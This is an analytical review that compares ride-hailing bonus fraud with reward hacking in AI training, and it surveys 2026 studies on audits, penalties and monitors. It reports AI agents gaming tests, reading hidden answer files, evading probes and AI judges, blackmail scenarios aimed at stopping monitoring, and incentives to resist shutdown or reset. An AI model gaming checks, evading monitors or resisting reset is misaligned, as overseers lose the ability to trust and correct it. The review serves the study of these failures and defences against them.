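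It is better to find gaps in a verifier before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes testing the verifier for faults, such as treating a program's printed output as proof that it works. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) describes repairing a verifier after agents have exploited it, then checking the repair against stronger agents. Platforms could rarely test a bonus this way, because they couldn't hire thousands of drivers to attack it before launch.

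*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes much the same approach in full-scale training. The developers had agents look for hacks in the training tasks over several rounds, repaired the tasks, and kept reviewing the model's work during training. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2 percent throughout. That figure excludes undetected hacks, and the developers also cancelled the reward for confirmed ones, so the repairs may explain only part of the low rate.

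### Random checks

A platform could investigate some accounts at random to learn about fraud its detectors miss. In AI training, the equivalent is to run a reliable but resource-intensive test on a random sample of the attempts that passed a simpler one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, using the same programming problems and the same cheat as Wong and colleagues. They started with a model that already cheated in about a quarter of its attempts and trained it for another 40 steps.

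An attempt received a reward of 3.5 if it passed the less reliable test and 0.5 if it failed. If the reliable test then showed that a passing attempt had cheated, the reward for that attempt became −2.5. The researchers ran the reliable test on about a third of the passing attempts and compared several ways of choosing which ones to check.

| Passing attempts checked | Cheating in the last ten steps |
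|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Single attempts, at random | 46–56% |
| All those on randomly chosen problems | 36–52% |
| All those on the problems with the fewest passes | close to 0% |

Random checks failed because they caught only a third of cheats, too few to meet Becker's condition for deterring crime. An undetected cheat earns 3 more than an honest failure and a detected one earns 3 less, so checks must catch more than half of all cheats to make cheating worse than honest failure on average.

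A larger penalty should lower that threshold. At −11.5, catching a fifth of cheats should be enough. With this penalty and random checks on 40 percent of passing attempts, cheating stayed low in one run but rose to 13.7 percent in another. The condition is therefore only a rough guide, partly because the training software rescales the scores within each group.

Checking the problems with the fewest passes worked better for two reasons. Early in training, 55 to 63 percent of these checks found a cheat, compared with about 45 percent of random checks. An uncaught cheat also does more harm when few other attempts pass, because its reward is further above the average. With GRPO's usual rescaling, a cheat that is one of 4 passes among 16 attempts is reinforced three times as strongly as one of 12 passes. The targeted method also needed about half as many checks in total, since there were fewer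 passes to check once cheating had fallen.

When the researchers checked only a tenth of passing attempts, cheating stayed above 40 percent. The evidence is also limited because the researchers used small models and a reliable test that the models couldn't cheat on.

Moya and colleagues got random checks to work with a different correction. They calculated which change to the model would make the cheats they caught less likely without slowing the rise in accepted answers, instead of lowering the score of each cheat. When they checked a random quarter of accepted answers, 95.2 percent of the digit sequences were correct, compared with 97.2 percent when they checked all of them. But almost every cheat in that task involved copying a misleading hint from the prompt, so the cheats they caught were much like the ones they missed. I expect checking a random quarter to work less well on tasks with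 more varied cheats.

Randomness can also help by making a monitor's mistakes harder to exploit. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70 or 90 percent of the time and wrong at random. These did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training, because their errors had no pattern for the model to learn. A developer might try to imitate this by switching at random between several judges, but this is untested, and doubtful when the same tricks fool all the judges.

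### Looking across many runs

Platforms found colluding accounts by searching for groups with too many links between them. A developer could do the same with agents, linking two runs when one reads a file that the other wrote, or when both contain the same unusual piece of code. A reviewer who saw a settings file in one solution might take it for ordinary test setup, but the same file in 40 solutions to unrelated problems would look odd.

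Looking for shared code is an untested way to catch agents that share exploits. It would probably produce many false alarms, because honest programmers reuse code too. Uber dropped links between users when they were based on information that too many users shared. A developer would need to ignore common code in the same way, which might hide an exploit once many agents used it.

The evidence is better for comparing runs to find what a monitor is missing. Wong and colleagues had an AI model list features of the solutions produced in training, then measured how common each feature was among known cheats. Explanations placed after the code appeared in 5 percent of cheats when there was no monitor and in 29 percent when an AI judge was penalizing the model. Labelled test results rose from 5 to 21 percent. Nobody could have seen these increases in a single solution, where an explanation is normal.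 However, the researchers knew for certain which solutions were cheats, which developers often don't know.

### Cancelling the reward or going back

Just as a platform can hold a driver's pay until it has checked the trip, an AI developer can finish checking an attempt before the model learns from it. This slows training, but a reward is much harder to take back once it has changed the model.

If a check finds a cheat in time, just cancelling the reward may be too mild. At each step, Li and colleagues checked the eight problems with the fewest passes. Cheating ended at 46 percent when they scored detected cheats as ordinary failures, and at 0.04 percent when they scored them −2.5. If every passing attempt at a checked problem is a cheat, cancelling the rewards makes all the scores equal, so the model learns nothing from that problem while it keeps learning to cheat from the unchecked ones.

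A negative reward is safe only if the check is very reliable. Wong and colleagues found that light penalties didn't stop the cheating when the model could fool the monitor. Heavier penalties suppressed it more but also gave the model more reason to evade the monitor. Under the heaviest penalties, 40 percent of runs broke down and produced only wrong answers. Google's accidental penalty also taught a model to hide its cheating.

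Developers can instead discard the attempts that a monitor flags, so the model learns nothing from them. Wong and colleagues compared this with penalizing flagged attempts, and the results depended on the monitor. When they penalized attempts flagged by a probe, which reads a model's internal activity, that activity shifted in ways that hid the cheating. Discarding the flagged attempts didn't cause this shift, but the model still learned the cheats that the probe missed. When the monitor was an AI judge, discarding was no better than penalizing.

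Discarding works better if it happens early. Developers often have a model imitate worked examples before reinforcement learning, and some of those examples may contain cheats. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), removing those examples kept cheating near zero throughout the later training, and the model's real performance still improved. But identifying them usually requires the same reliable check that was impractical to use everywhere.

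If cheating has already spread, the developer can return to an earlier version of the model, provided someone can tell when the cheating began. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), AI agents looked for this moment by sampling versions saved throughout training, then narrowing down the interval in which the behaviour changed. They succeeded in three of four cases. In the fourth, the agent compared only the first and last versions, which can reveal cheating but not when it started. The successful cases mostly involved obvious shortcuts, such as repeated words or templates.

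Going back does little good if the model then trains on the same flawed reward, because it will probably learn the same cheat again. Wong and colleagues tested a better version of the idea. They took three runs that had ended in cheating, trained a probe on the cheats, and repeated the runs from the beginning with the probe in place and the problems in the same order. None of the three ended in cheating, and the model showed no sign of learning to evade the probe. In seven new runs with the problems in a different order, the probe still suppressed cheating, but the model's internal activity shifted to avoid the probe.

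Of these experiments, this one comes closest to catching a cheat and starting again with better information. It requires paying for training twice, which Wong and colleagues think would be too expensive for most commercial models.

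## Where drivers are a poor model for AI agents

AI developers can return a model to its state before it began cheating and start again, as Wong and colleagues did. Platforms can't do this with a driver, so in this respect the developer's task is easier. Other differences make it harder. The first is that a reward in training changes a model more than pay changes a driver.

### What a reward leaves behind

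Drivers usually fake trips for the money, so they should stop when the bonus ends. Training can reinforce a model's habits even if the model doesn't pursue reward, and those habits remain after developers release the model and stop giving rewards. Researchers disagree about whether capable models also come to pursue the score itself, as the agents that spent days studying a grader in July 2026 seemed to do.

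In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a small Qwen model, each with a different reward model. They tested the model before and after training with questions about 300 things that don't exist, such as invented laws and novels. Before training, it made up details 83 percent of the time. Training with one reward model raised that to 97 percent, and training with the other lowered it to 17 percent. But the second copy also left 67 percent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, up from 10 percent. Few of the training prompts were about things that don't exist, so the copies had picked up general habits.

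Rewarding a model for cheating can also make it behave worse in other ways. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained Llama-3.3-70B on 103 programming problems with wrong tests and gave it hints about how to cheat. They also put it in scenarios where it could blackmail someone to stop a new monitoring system, or frame a colleague for a legal violation. Its average misbehaviour score rose as it learned to cheat, but did not rise in runs where it never learned to.

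Repairing the tests prevented this, and so did telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this case. A model told this still cheated on the problems, but otherwise behaved much like models that had never learned to cheat. No platform could sensibly try this remedy on drivers. It may not be reliable for models either, since another group found no measurable benefit with the ones it tested. Jose and Stastny also tried giving the model the message before this training, through about 56,000 invented documents that described reward hacking as helpful. The model then spoke approvingly of cheating, but after the same training it misbehaved more than a model that had never seen the documents.

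Mistakes in the reward do more harm with AI agents than with drivers. A platform that pays a bonus for a fake trip loses that money, but a developer who rewards an agent for cheating may end up with a worse model.

### Nothing to forfeit

Fines and bans work on drivers who have savings, a reputation or other work to protect. A language model has none of these. Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, gives a short proof of why this matters. Suppose an agent chooses from a set of possible actions $\mathcal{A}$ the one with the highest expected payoff $u$. If two incentive schemes $I$ and $I'$ satisfy

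$$\mathcal{A}_I = \mathcal{A}_{I'} \quad\text{and}\quad u(\cdot \mid I) = u(\cdot \mid I'),$$

then the best action is the same under both. A bonus that the agent can't spend therefore has no effect, unless the agent responds to the words that announce it. Su calls the proposition trivial and uses it as a check on whether a proposed incentive is real.

Su also tested the effect of wording alone. A model did 60 office tasks twice, once with neutral instructions and once with a message that its bonus and continued employment depended on success. It got 90 percent right without the message and 87 percent with it, a difference that chance could easily explain ($p = 0.62$). But most of the tasks were too easy to show an effect. Nearly all the failures came from 15 scheduling tasks, and the model solved nine of those without the message and eight with it. The model also almost never claimed a success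 it hadn't achieved, so the test provides little evidence about whether a bonus or a threat affects cheating.

In another part of the experiment, valuable tasks went to a stronger model with a larger thinking budget, every failed task got a second try, and success rose to 100 percent. Su attributes the rise to a better allocation of resources, but these changes also added resources. The result shows that the extra resources helped, not that an agent works harder to earn them.

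Words about money can still change what a model does. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models on choosing a supplier for a company. The instructions said the law required a supplier with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier cost $5,200, compared with $2,800 for one without the certificate. Google's Gemini 3 Flash obeyed the law every time when the instructions mentioned no penalty. It obeyed 34 percent of the time when they mentioned an unlikely fine of $2,400, and every time when they mentioned a likely fine of $7,200.

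The small fine only equalled the saving, so a company certain to be fined would still lose nothing by breaking the rule. People can react in the same way. In a well-known study of day-care centres, more parents came late after the centres began fining them for it. But the company would pay the supplier fine, so Gemini may have been weighing its employer's costs, with nothing of its own at risk. Five of the 12 models still obeyed every time with the small fine. A developer who isn't sure how a model will react may do better to state the rule and leave out the penalty.

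Penalties in training don't require the model to own anything, and the model can't avoid them by withdrawing money first. But they also work differently from fines. Under Becker's condition for deterring crime, a rare large fine can deter as well as a frequent small one. Wang and colleagues compared rare large penalties with frequent small ones in training, keeping the average penalty the same. They measured how often AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to those it gave before training.

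| Share of attempts checked | Relative size of fine | Answers preferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 66.6% |
| 2% | 50 | 67.2% |
| 20% | 5 | 71.4% |

A driver can fear a large fine that only other drivers have received. The models in this experiment learned only from fines that the training software applied to them, and the rare, large fines also made their training erratic. These models had only 1 to 2 billion parameters, so larger models may respond differently.

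### A test borrowed from criminology

In October 2026, a study tested directly whether theories of human offending apply to reward hacking. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, began with 2,310 conversations with seven models. One part used a questionnaire on impatience, with choices such as $11 today or $30 in a week. It assumes that a sum $A$ paid after $D$ days is worth

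$$\frac{A}{1+kD}$$

today, so a higher $k$ means more impatience. Another part described work dilemmas and asked whether the model would take a shortcut, such as skipping a failing test.

In the second study, five of the models wrote 20 small programs. As in ImpossibleBench, one of the tests for each program contradicted the written instructions. The researchers also told some agents that they had failed repeatedly or might be shut down, and told some that a human auditor would review every change. They registered their predictions for this study before collecting the data.

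| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| Pressure makes models more impatient | Held: $k$ rose 2.8-fold in new conversations and 12.6-fold when pressure came as a follow-up |
| Pressure makes models readier to say they would take a shortcut | Held, but almost only when the researchers told models to assume human impulses |
| Models that choose a shortcut make the excuses offenders make | Held: 3.23 kinds of excuse per answer, against 0.02 in honest answers |
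| Pressure makes agents cheat more | Failed after correction for multiple tests |
| Mentioning an auditor makes agents cheat less | Failed after correction for multiple tests |
| What models say about shortcuts barely predicts what they do | Held: GPT-5.6 chose none in 200 dilemmas, then cheated in 103 of 120 tasks |

The comparison with people worked best for the models' statements. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because models learn from human writing, which is full of excuses. The follow-up result also suggests that a model treats a repeated question as a request for a different answer.

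The choice of model affected actions far more than pressure or the auditor did. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 tasks, while Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of two models added later, cheated in all 120 of its tasks. Although the two predictions failed, later analysis found effects for some kinds of pressure and some models. Among the three original models that cheated, repeated failure raised cheating from 68 to 86 percent, but the threat of shutdown had no effect. Mentioning an auditor reduced GPT-5.6's cheating from 97 to 75 percent but had no effect on DeepSeek or Qwen, even though those two had been the most likely to cite the risk of getting caught when they refused a shortcut.

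One added sentence reduced cheating more than any threat did. It told agents to follow the written instructions if a test contradicted them, leave the test failing and report the conflict. With that sentence and an assurance that such a report was acceptable, none of the seven models cheated in 280 further tasks. Many Uber drivers, by contrast, faked trips even though the company's rules already prohibited it.

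But the addition both stated a rule and gave an honest agent a way to succeed. A driver who is one trip short of a Quest has no such option. The programs were also tiny, and strict instructions did much less to stop cheating on the larger projects in ImpossibleBench.

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1938 that people who accept a goal but lack a legitimate way to reach it may turn to an illegitimate one. That describes both the driver and the agent fairly well. Deterrence theories, which a platform relies on when it threatens drivers with bans, fit this comparison less well.

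### Many copies of one model

Drivers differ in honesty and skill, so a loophole usually spreads through a city gradually. Copies of one model may all find it at once. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how much copies have in common by asking them to make forecasts. If the errors of $n$ forecasters have an average correlation of $\rho$, together they are worth about

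$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Copies of the same model had a correlation of 0.68, so ten of them were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. Even a million copies would be worth less than 1.5.

Using different models helps less than one might expect. Their errors had a correlation of 0.40, so ten of them are equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found in simulated financial markets that two strong models from different companies had more closely related errors than two weak models from the same company. Developers also train small models to imitate large ones, and *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (2026) warns that the small models can inherit the large models' weaknesses.

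Wang and colleagues found that models in training didn't exploit AI graders from their own family any more than other graders, even though those graders slightly favoured their own family's answers. The amount of data used to train the grader mattered much more. When the researchers picked the answer the grader scored highest out of 64, 42 percent of the apparent improvement was false with a grader trained on 5,000 comparisons, and 17 percent with one trained on 80,000.

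The similarity between copies also helps the developer. Testing one copy gives information about all of them, and one repair can fix them all, whereas Grab had to close tens of thousands of accounts separately. But any weakness the tests miss will be in every copy.

### Replay, inspection and repair

Ozer and Nti could learn the effect of their extra sentence because they reran the same tasks on the same models and changed almost nothing else. A platform can't do this with a driver, who remembers the first attempt and needs to earn money in the meantime.

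Repeating an experiment can also settle questions that the driver cases leave open. Interviews in Indonesia couldn't show whether low pay caused cheating, because fares, bonuses and rules had all changed. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) studied models that solved problems honestly for a while during training and then returned to cheating. The researchers limited how many correct solutions could count towards each training step, and the cheating returned sooner when the limit was lower. For these models, at least, too little reward for honest work did cause cheating.

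A developer may be able to remove the part of a model that cheats. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026), researchers directed what a model learned from suspected cheating into a separate add-on, then removed the add-on. Before the removal, the model used one kind of cheat in up to 38 percent of attempts. Afterwards, cheating of every kind fell to nearly zero, and the share of problems the model solved honestly was still about 16 percentage points higher than before training. In other tests, on a toy model with 135 million parameters, the method reduced cheating more than any alternative, even though the monitors could recognise only some of the cheats.

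Repairs can also fail in a way Uber would recognize. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes simulations in which researchers kept adding rules to close loopholes. Many rules blocked the wording of an exploit without correcting the reward, and models kept using the same exploit in less obvious forms.

Inspection also takes time. After the July attack, METR called for outside investigators to establish whether particular training runs had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. The Decoder reported that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Developers are still much better off than platforms, which can't rerun a driver's week with a larger bonus to see what the driver would have done.

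### When one failure is too many

If Uber had reached its target of 0.5 percent fraud in China, it would still have paid bonuses on about 5,000 fake trips a day, or about $24,000 a day at 30 yuan each. A platform can accept this loss and stop investing in detection when catching another fake trip costs more than it saves.

Many AI cheats are just as tolerable, such as a program that charges the wrong postage. But an agent that breaks into another company's computers can do serious harm the first time. In Planned Obsolescence, one investigator of the July attack called it a major warning shot and possibly the last.

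If each run has a probability $p$ of a disastrous failure, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one in $N$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

If each run has a one-in-a-million risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure in a million runs is 63 percent. To reduce that chance to 1 percent, the developer must lower the risk per run to about one in 100 million. Showing this by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, would take about 300 million runs without a failure, under conditions like those of real use. The 240 honest runs that the Claude models completed are too few to rule out a failure rate of 1 percent at that confidence level.

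Platforms face some of these risks as well. The driver accounts on sale in China let people skip Uber's criminal record checks, and a dangerous driver can do more harm than a bonus budget can cover. For such risks, preventing the action is safer than penalizing it afterwards. Prevention is often easier with an agent. Ozer and Nti ran their agents' code without a network connection, whereas a platform can't take away a driver's phone.

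### Rights and complaints

A developer can penalize a model without notice, explanation or appeal. Courts and regulators in Europe have required more from Uber, and platforms also have to consider what drivers think is fair. Castro and colleagues rejected direct dispatch for airports partly because they expected drivers to find it unfair. A developer could assign tasks to agents directly without hearing any objection.

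This makes enforcement easier but removes a way to catch its mistakes. A driver who wrongly loses an account has a strong reason to complain, and the complaint may expose a faulty detector, but a model penalized for honest work doesn't complain.

Developers can recover some of this information by letting agents object to the task. The Claude models reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 tasks. Moonshot's Kimi K3 cheated in 83 of 120 tasks but clearly explained the conflict in 70 of those, and asked the team to correct the test. A developer who read these reports could repair the test before training on it.

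### Agents with memory and budgets

Agents may come to resemble drivers more closely. Meta's Muse gives each user's agent its own email address and virtual computer, and such agents can remember past work. If an agent's budget or permissions could be taken away, it would have something to lose.

Su worked out when the prospect of future bonuses would keep such an agent working hard. Let $u_H$ be its average net gain from a task when it works hard, $u_L$ its gain when it coasts, and $\delta$ the value it puts on the next task's gain relative to the present one. If coasting once ends all future bonuses, the agent should work hard when

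$$\delta \ge \frac{u_L-u_H}{u_L}.$$

With gains of 6 for hard work and 7 for coasting, $\delta$ has to be at least 0.14. But Su's proof assumes that coasting always ends the bonuses, while the rule it describes ends them after a verified failure. An agent can also fail after working hard, or succeed after coasting. If it keeps its bonuses with probability $q_H$ after hard work and $q_L$ after coasting, the condition becomes

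$$\delta \ge \frac{u_L-u_H}{q_H u_L-q_L u_H}.$$

With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7, the agent needs a $\delta$ of at least 0.48. The threat is weaker because it also punishes honest failures.

Su then simulated an agent programmed to respond to pay and to the length of its service. Raising its bonus by half had no clear effect on the value it produced relative to its cost, and neither did removing the benefits of long service. Cutting its permissions to a low level reduced that value by three-quarters, mainly because it could no longer do some of the work. Su argues that the bonuses were already large enough to keep the agent working. That explanation is plausible, but it means the simulation doesn't show any benefit from a lasting identity.

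Experiments with real models give mixed results. When Okamoto and colleagues told xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast that another company had paid a fine, it obeyed the rule 92 percent of the time, up from 8 percent. An agent that remembered such cases might behave better. But when *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) let agents punish one another over several rounds of a group game, their contributions fell slightly. Among people, punishment raised contributions in the last round by about 12 tokens.

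Memory can also preserve a bad habit. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), models played ten word games in a row and remembered the earlier ones. A hidden file contained the answer. Three of the five models sometimes read it, often only after several games, and a model that had read it once almost always did so again, much like a driver who keeps using a trick that works. Nobody punished the models for reading the file, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would also have remembered a penalty.

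Su also warns that an agent that values its future budget has a reason to resist a shutdown or a reset, and may have tools to do so, such as an email account. Su proposes giving new agents few permissions and making resets easy for the owner. But the more an agent values continuing, the better the threat of a reset works and the more reason the agent has to prevent one.
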